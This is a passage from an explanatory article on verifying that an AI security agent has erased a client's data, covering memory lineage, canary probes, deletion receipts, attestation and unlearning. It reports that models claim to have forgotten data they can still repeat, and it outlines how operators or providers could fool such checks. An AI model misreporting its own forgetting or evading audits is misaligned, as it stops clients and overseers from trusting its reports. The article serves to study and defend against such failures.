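| Memories lost after forgetting 10% of sources | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before any deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

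Writing from short passages was better on every measure, even before any deletion. Its one disadvantage is that small models copied secrets word for word more often. An operator that adopted this method without encryption that follows the lineage could make its leaks worse.

The last row shows what happened when the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining sources. For whole sessions, the model had to process 169 sessions again, which took 19 minutes. For short passages, it had to rewrite only 57. Every new memory had only surviving sources as parents, so the guarantee still held.

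mem0 shows how much an existing product could lose. It gives its model the last ten messages each time it writes, so one deleted message can affect many later memories. When Ameur and colleagues added LinEra to mem0 and deleted the two messages containing secrets, no secret remained in the files, but only 1 of the 11 memories survived. In the longer run, 3 of 130 did.

Ameur and colleagues say other repair methods offer less protection or require more resources. Execution-state unlearning replays the agent's work without the forgotten input, which they describe as resource-intensive and liable to leave residue in storage. Replaying a penetration test could also mean attacking the hospital's servers again. MemoRepair withdraws the memories derived from a deleted source but doesn't protect them if someone later steals the storage.

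A security agent that wrote memories during its ordinary work would probably lose more than these experiments suggest, because its prompts can contain tens of thousands of tokens of tool output, all of which would count as parents. The operator could have a separate program write each memory from a short piece of output, but a finding that depends on details from several servers would still need a longer passage.

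### What erasing an engagement does to shared lessons

None of these experiments involved security agents or whole engagements, so the consequences for an operator have to be inferred. These consequences depend mainly on whether anything the agent wrote leaves the engagement's own store.

If no data leaves the engagement, the operator doesn't need LinEra at the end of the job. Destroying the engagement's key is enough, as long as the embeddings and backups also can't be read without it. LinEra would be more useful for a returning client, when the operator wants to erase one password and everything derived from it but keep the rest of what the agent has stored about that client.

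A shared lesson changes this. If the agent wrote it with any of the hospital's records in the prompt, the sound rule makes it a descendant of the hospital's engagement, so erasing the engagement also erases the lesson. Removing the hospital's name from the lesson makes no difference, because the rule depends only on what was in the prompt. A lesson based on several clients' records is more likely to be erased. If it draws on *g* engagements and a share *q* of clients ask for complete erasure, it survives with probability about (1 − *q*)<sup>*g*</sup>. With *q* = 5%, a lesson from three engagements has an 86% chance of surviving, and one that the agent has revised after each of 40 engagements has a 13% chance.

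If every client's contract requires complete erasure, *q* is 1 and no such lesson survives. An operator whose agent carries lessons from its clients' engagements to the next job can't promise all of those clients that nothing derived from their engagements will remain.

Rewriting a lost lesson wouldn't help much, because an operator that destroys each client's files at the end of the job has nothing left to rewrite it from. LinEra's model could rewrite its memories because the other sources were still there. Keeping Company B's files in case erasing Hospital A's data damaged a shared lesson would defeat the purpose of deletion.

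Deleting an engagement's data doesn't affect lessons from practice machines or public sources, because those lessons aren't derived from client records. To keep a lesson from a client's engagement, an operator could ask the client to approve the exact text, then store it as a new source with no parent records. Deleting the engagement's data would then leave the lesson in place, so the contract should name it as an exception to the promise of deletion. The operator should ask for approval before destroying the engagement's key, while the client can still compare the lesson with the records it came from.

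## Whether an outsider can check that an agent has forgotten

Suppose the operator destroys the key to Hospital A's engagement and tells the hospital that the data is gone. The hospital can't check, because it has no access to the operator's machines. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the same problem for AI services in general, where outside researchers usually have no way to verify a provider's promise not to log certain data.

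The operator's letter could mean any of four things:

- The agent no longer repeats the data.
- The operator's store no longer holds the data.
- Nobody has a usable key to any encrypted copy.
- No copy exists anywhere.

One of these can be true while another is false. An agent told not to reveal the contractor's password may never repeat it, even though the password is still in the store. The store may be empty while a backup and its key remain in another building. The operator may have destroyed every key while an engineer still has a screenshot. The hospital most wants to know that no copy exists anywhere, but nobody can search every place a copy might be.

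| Method | What it can support | Whom the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Nothing | The agent |
| Probing with planted secrets | The agent seldom repeats the data when asked in that way | The operator, to connect the probes to the agent it really uses |
| Signed receipt | The operator stated that its store no longer holds the data | The operator |
| Inspection | The listed storage no longer holds the data | The inspector, the makers of the storage, and the operator to list all of it |
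| Key destruction in a hardware module | Nobody can use that key again | The module's maker, and the operator not to have copied the key or the decrypted data |
| Remote attestation | The machine ran known software that keeps nothing | The chip's maker, whoever examined the software, and everyone who receives data from the machine |

### Asking and probing

Ohrimenko found that models report having forgotten information they can still repeat, so asking the agent is useless as a check. The hospital learns more by trying to make the agent reveal data it should have forgotten.

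The hospital can test for retained data by planting a canary, a unique secret created only for the test. Before the engagement, it puts an invented password of 12 random letters and digits in a configuration file that the agent is likely to read. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ such passwords, so an agent that later produces the right one has almost certainly retained it. The hospital also has to confirm that the agent found the canary, for example by checking that it appears among the findings, because an agent that never read the canary couldn't repeat it even if the deletion had failed. After the deletion, the hospital questions the agent in a new session, set up like another client's job, and searches the answers for the canary.

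Suppose the agent would reveal the canary in response to a share *p* of questions of this kind. If the questions are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no leak is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 4.9%. So if the hospital asks 300 questions and sees no leak, it can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. The limit is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions.

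A leak rate below 1% can still expose the secret. An agent that leaks in response to 0.5% of questions has a 22% chance of passing the 300-question test, and an intruder who could ask it 1,000 questions would have an over 99% chance of getting the secret. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, and 300 rewordings of one question are not. The 1% limit applies only to the kind of question the hospital asked, and an attacker with a better prompt may succeed much more often.

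Probing also can't distinguish an agent that has deleted information from one that still has it but doesn't reveal it. In one set-up, *MemLeak* (2026), a benchmark for agent memories that include images, deletes nothing and gives the model every message, along with an instruction not to use or reveal the information to be forgotten. If the model obeyed, the agent would pass the hospital's test with the password still in its store.

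The researchers also point out that when mem0 is asked to forget something, it deletes only text entries and leaves image files, image embeddings, and derived facts. Security agents often take screenshots, so the hospital should put one canary on a web page that the agent is likely to capture. In a simulated version of Letta, another memory system, the model receives a numbered list of its memories and picks the ones to delete. It can remove only what it can describe in words, so pictures are again the most likely to survive.

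Chakraborttii and colleagues found a probe that relies on search times instead of answers. In a FAISS index of 1,000 passages, a search near a deleted embedding took 34.8 microseconds both before and after a logical deletion, but 33.3 microseconds after real removal. They present this as a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a client could in principle use it to test whether a store has removed records or only hidden them. Ordinary network delays would hide the 1.5-microsecond difference, however. An honest operator would also fail the test if it destroyed the encryption key but left the unreadable embeddings in the index, because searches would still pass through them.

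All of these probes depend on the operator connecting the hospital to the agent actually in use. The operator could connect the hospital to a clean copy instead.

The hospital can avoid this problem by using a canary that attaches the invented password to a decoy account, which gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when anyone logs in. A login two years later would disprove the operator's claim by showing that a copy had survived, even if no probe could reach it. But the alarm detects only copies that somebody uses, so the absence of an alarm can't confirm the claim.

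### Deletion receipts

A deletion receipt is a signed statement by the operator's system that a deletion took place. Ameur and colleagues describe ForgetAgent, a system that logically deletes records from several layers of an agent's memory and issues deletion receipts. They point out that logical deletion depends on trusting the store afterwards.

Chakraborttii and colleagues' system issues a receipt when it destroys a user's key for one period, or epoch, and starts the next. It calculates a hash of four items,

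*h* = SHA-256(user ID, old epoch ID, new epoch ID, time)

and signs *h* with the operator's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the four items.

The signature verifies only who made the statement, although Chakraborttii and colleagues describe the result as erasure that an outsider can verify cryptographically. None of the four items depends on the discarded key or the embeddings, so an operator could produce an identical receipt without deleting anything. An honest operator's receipt can also be wrong. Chakraborttii and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full control of the machine could take the key from memory before the deletion, and that anyone who copied the unencrypted embeddings earlier could still turn them back into text.

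A better deletion receipt would be tied to a list made in advance. At the start of the job, the operator could send the hospital a signed list of every store the agent can write to, with the identifier of the key that protects each one. The receipt would have to account for every entry, and the hospital could compare both documents with the action log. This would probably reveal a storage volume that the operator had forgotten, but a dishonest operator could leave a volume off the list.

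### Inspecting the storage

An independent inspector can examine the storage itself instead of relying on the operator's signature. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), also known as SP 800-88 Revision 2, is the current US guidance on erasing storage and replaced a 2014 version. According to NIST's announcement, the new version focuses on how an organisation should run an erasure programme and refers readers to other standards for most techniques, except cryptographic erasure, whose section is now longer.

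NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (public draft, July 2025) distinguishes between verification and validation. Verifying an erasure means checking that the technique ran properly, for instance by looking at the tool's completion status and any errors. Validating it means deciding whether the data is gone, to a standard the organisation can accept. An erasure can pass verification and fail validation. In NIST's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity makes only 900 GB available to its user and manages the rest itself. A tool could overwrite all 900 GB without an error and leave old data in the remainder.

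NIST doesn't call for detailed sampling of a drive's contents unless the organisation requires it. An operator could therefore follow the guidance by checking little more than a tool's status report. A hospital that wants someone to search the disk for its canaries has to put that in the contract.

An operator that rents its storage from a cloud provider can't reach the physical disks, and according to the draft, cryptographic erasure may then be the only practical option. The draft requires the operator to have encrypted the data before first storing it, and to erase every copy of the key. NIST warns against relying on the method when someone has backed up the key or left it with a third party, unless the organisation is confident about how the key was stored and managed. The inspector therefore has to examine the key service's records as well as the storage.

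The draft also lists what a certificate of erasure should contain: the device's make, model and serial number, the method, the tool and its version, how someone verified the result, and that person's name and signature. Information about backups is optional, but the hospital should insist on it because a backup is one of the most likely places for the contractor's password to survive.

Even complete certificates don't show that the operator erased everything. NIST points out that unless an organisation tracks its devices from the day they arrive, its records show only that it erased particular ones. The inspector also needs a starting inventory, and has to take somebody's word that it is complete.

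Shared disks make inspection harder. NIST prefers erasing a whole device to erasing part of one, because it is hard to confirm that no data spilled outside the chosen area. If Hospital A's files are on the same drive as Company B's, the operator can't erase the whole drive, and an inspector working for the hospital shouldn't read all of it. Separate storage and a separate encryption key for each engagement would solve both problems.

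### Filling the memory

In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to confirm that a device has erased its memory without opening it. They called it a proof of secure erasure and designed it for small devices, such as sensors, that might contain malicious code.

The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store it all only by overwriting everything else. The checker then asks for the data back. Instead of returning all of it, the device can return a short code calculated from all the data, using a key made from the last bits to arrive. Because the key comes last, the device can't start the calculation until it has stored the rest.

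If the device keeps a secret of *b* bits, it lacks room for *b* bits of the random data and has to guess them when asked to return everything. The guess succeeds with a probability of at most 2<sup>−*b*</sup>. A 16-character password takes 128 bits in an ordinary text format, so a device that kept one would pass the check with a probability of at most 2<sup>−128</sup>, which is effectively zero.

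The proof covers only one device's memory. If the operator has a copy of the password on another machine, the device still passes. The device could also forward the random data to a second machine and fetch it when the checker asks, so the method works only if the device can't communicate with anything except the checker during the check. A hospital can't arrange that for a server in the operator's data centre, where storage is plentiful and the operator controls the network. The hospital also can't confirm how large the server's disk is.

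The method could work for an operator that brings a testing machine to the hospital. Before the machine left the building, the hospital's staff could unplug its network cable, confirm how much storage it contains, and fill that storage. This would show that the machine held none of the hospital's data when it left, but not what it had sent to the model provider during the job.

### Destroying a key in a hardware module

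When set up properly, a hardware security module never releases the keys it creates. An operator can have the module create a key for the hospital's engagement and use that key to protect the keys that encrypt the agent's storage. At the end of the job, the operator orders the module to destroy the key it created. Some modules sign a record of the order with a key of their own, which gives the hospital evidence that doesn't come from the operator's software.

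This is stronger than an ordinary receipt because an independent laboratory may have tested the module. NIST's draft requires US federal agencies to use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard. But many modules let an administrator copy keys to a second module in case the first fails, so the hospital would need to know that the operator had switched this feature off or destroyed both copies.

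A deeper weakness is that the agent's machine has to decrypt its own files to read them. While the machine runs, the disk key is normally in its ordinary memory, and the module protects only the key that encrypts the disk key. The operator's staff could copy the disk key or the decrypted files. Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest using drives with their own processors, which would search and decrypt the embeddings internally so that the main machine never handled the keys.

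The hospital can also keep the module itself. The operator's machine would then need the hospital's module to unlock the storage each time it started. When the job ended, the hospital would destroy the key itself, so it wouldn't need evidence of this from the operator. It would still have to trust that the operator hadn't saved decrypted data elsewhere during the job, and it could rule that out only by knowing what software the machine was running.

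### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software a remote machine is running. As the machine starts, its hardware calculates a hash of each program it loads, known as a measurement. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that the machine's software can't read. The signature also covers a fresh random number from the checker, so the machine can't reuse an old answer. The checker compares the measurements with those of software that it, or someone it trusts, has examined. If they match, the checker encrypts its data so that only that machine can read it.

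Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, is a large-scale example. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC software in a public log that nobody can alter without detection. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the attestations of several PCC servers and encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log. The equipment that distributes requests among the servers has no key to decrypt the requests.

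The software on those servers is meant to keep nothing. The server deletes a user's data once it has sent the reply. If a fault leaves something on the disk, the next restart makes it unreadable, because a security chip generates new random encryption keys each time and never saves them. Apple also removed remote logins and debugging tools, so its own engineers can't look inside a running server. The servers have no general logging, and only predefined records can leave the machine.

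Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces the release of source code for several components, including the one that builds and checks attestations and the one that filters the logs. Apple also gives researchers a virtual PCC server to test and pays them for finding flaws. But it allows itself up to 90 days to publish a program after adding the program's measurement to the transparency log. A user's device may therefore trust software that nobody outside Apple has read yet, although Apple couldn't later hide that it had used it.

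Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses an approach that is harder to apply to a security agent than to a single request. PCC can discard everything after a reply, but the agent needs its notes until the test ends. PCC's servers also run only code that Apple has signed, whereas a penetration-testing agent writes new attack scripts as it works, and a measurement taken when the machine started would not cover them.

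An operator could run the agent in a virtual machine and attest the software around it. That software would control the disk and allow only the network connections the job needs. The hospital's own module would release the storage key only to a machine with the right attestation. The agent could then run any script inside the machine, because no script could open another route out. The hospital would have good evidence that the machine hadn't copied the hospital's data elsewhere, and could make the stored data unreadable by destroying the key.

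Even then, data leaves through the permitted routes. The model provider's servers would need similar protection and their own attestation. The operator's staff read the report, and they see much more if they watch the agent work. Attestation can't cover anything they copy down.

### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Since 2025, researchers have published several attacks that undermine this. In some, they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory chips and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processors encrypted the same value at the same address the same way each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out a signing key. Anyone with that key can produce a valid attestation for approved software while running something else. Other attacks exploit flaws in the processor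 and require only control of the software on the host machine. Chip makers can often repair those flaws with updates, but they have generally treated physical tampering as out of scope for these features.

This matters a lot for the hospital, because an operator that owns its servers has physical access to them. The operator is then best placed to attack the attestation, and its honesty is what the hospital wants to check. If a large cloud provider owns the servers instead, the operator would need help from someone at the provider to cheat.

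Apple assumes that a skilled attacker may get hold of a PCC server. It photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks in the data centre. It also tries to limit what an attacker could gain from any one server. Requests carry no information about who sent them, they pass through a relay run by another company, and only a few servers can read each one. An attacker who broke into one server would get a small random sample of requests and couldn't choose whose. A security firm can't copy that last protection, because it knows which machine is running the hospital's test.

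Apple has since extended the service to machines it doesn't build. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers at Google with Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple says it doesn't rely on those chips' protections alone. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, it requires attestations based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key shouldn't be enough to pass the check. It also keeps a permanent record of every machine in the fleet. According to Google Cloud, the software on the host machines is open source so that outsiders can inspect it. However, users must now trust more companies than before, and Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview.

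### When the operator trains on engagement data

If an operator trains its model on data from the hospital's job, that data also affects the model's weights, which the storage checks don't cover. *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it uses the service just to run models. If Apple also trained models there, leaving no trace would probably be impossible.

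No key covers only the hospital's share of the weights. Every saved copy of the trained model carries the hospital's influence, and any later model the operator builds from it may too.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence. Its usual aim is a model that nobody could distinguish from one that had never seen the data. Let *D* be all the training data, *D*<sub>A</sub> the hospital's part, *A* the training method and *U* the unlearning method. For every set *S* of possible models, the strictest definitions require

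Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*<sub>A</sub>) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> · Pr[*A*(*D* without *D*<sub>A</sub>) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. When *ε* and *δ* are close to zero, unlearning produces nearly the same range of models, with nearly the same probabilities, as training again without the hospital.

Retraining the model from scratch meets this standard exactly but takes a lot of computation. Other methods need less because they adjust the existing weights until the model is unlikely to produce the unwanted text. For large language models, these methods rarely come with a guarantee that they meet the standard, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten text by training the model a little more on related material or by rounding its weights. Chakraborttii and colleagues add that unlearning does not remove embeddings from a search index, so an operator would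 have to delete those as well.

The hospital can test for a trace in the weights with paired canaries. It invents 100 pairs of random strings, picks one string from each pair by coin toss, and plants only that one in its systems. After the unlearning, it measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model retains no trace of the planted strings, the planted one should have the higher probability in about 50 of the 100 pairs. A count of 65 or more would be strong evidence of a trace, because without one it would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The operator has to give the hospital access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't provide.

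A dishonest provider could pass this test in several ways. It could answer the hospital from a cleaned copy while other clients used the original model. If it could work out which strings were canaries, it could train the model to treat them as improbable without removing the description of the hospital's network. It could also keep the raw data and train on it again the following month.

An inspector who had the model's weights still couldn't determine exactly which data went into them, because different sets of training data can produce the same weights, or nearly the same. Attestation could show which model file a server had loaded, which would prevent the provider from switching models for the test, but it wouldn't show whether the provider still had the data.

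It is much easier not to train on engagements at all. If an operator still wants to train, it can leave the main model unchanged and put everything learned from the hospital into an adapter, a small separate file of adjustments applied when the model runs. Deleting the adapter then removes the hospital's influence, provided that the operator never merged it into the main model or used its output to train another model. An outsider can use the other methods to check, at least partly, that the file was deleted.

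### Whether partial checks are worth having

None of these methods can show that no copy exists. A sceptic might conclude that receipts and attestations provide little assurance, and that the hospital still has to rely on the operator's honesty.

People who build these systems reply that without even a partial check, the hospital would have to trust far more people. With an ordinary cloud service, it depends on every administrator who can log in and on every new version of the software. Suppose 50 people could each copy its data, and each has a 0.5% chance of doing so during the year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 22%. If a design like PCC's reduces the number to four people, the chance is 2%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reducing the number of people who could copy the data helps even if some still can.

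They can also point out that many leaks are accidents. Apple's examples include a software update that unintentionally starts logging user data, and an administrator who copies user data while trying to rescue a failing server. The people responsible aren't trying to deceive anyone, so they wouldn't tamper with a chip or forge a receipt. A public log of software gives outsiders a chance to notice the first mistake, and a server without remote logins prevents the second. A receipt that must list every data store would expose a forgotten volume.

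Receipts are also useful after something goes wrong. If the hospital's decoy account raises an alarm a year later, a signed statement that the operator had destroyed every copy is much better evidence than a salesperson's email. An operator that knows this has a reason to check that every copy is gone before it signs.

This reply is convincing when data might be kept by mistake or by an individual member of staff. It is weaker when the operator itself wants to keep the data, because the operator writes the list of stores and may own the servers. Clients may also believe that a document called a proof of erasure establishes more than it does. The contract can reduce that risk by stating what each piece of evidence covers, for example that the hospital's key no longer exists, and by listing the people and companies who could still have a copy.

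The hospital has a better check than any of these for the contractor's password. Once the contractor has changed it, staff can try the old password and see the login fail. They have no similar test for the map of the hospital's network, which stays accurate until the hospital replaces its equipment. The map is therefore a stronger reason than the password to pay for an inspector or an attested machine.
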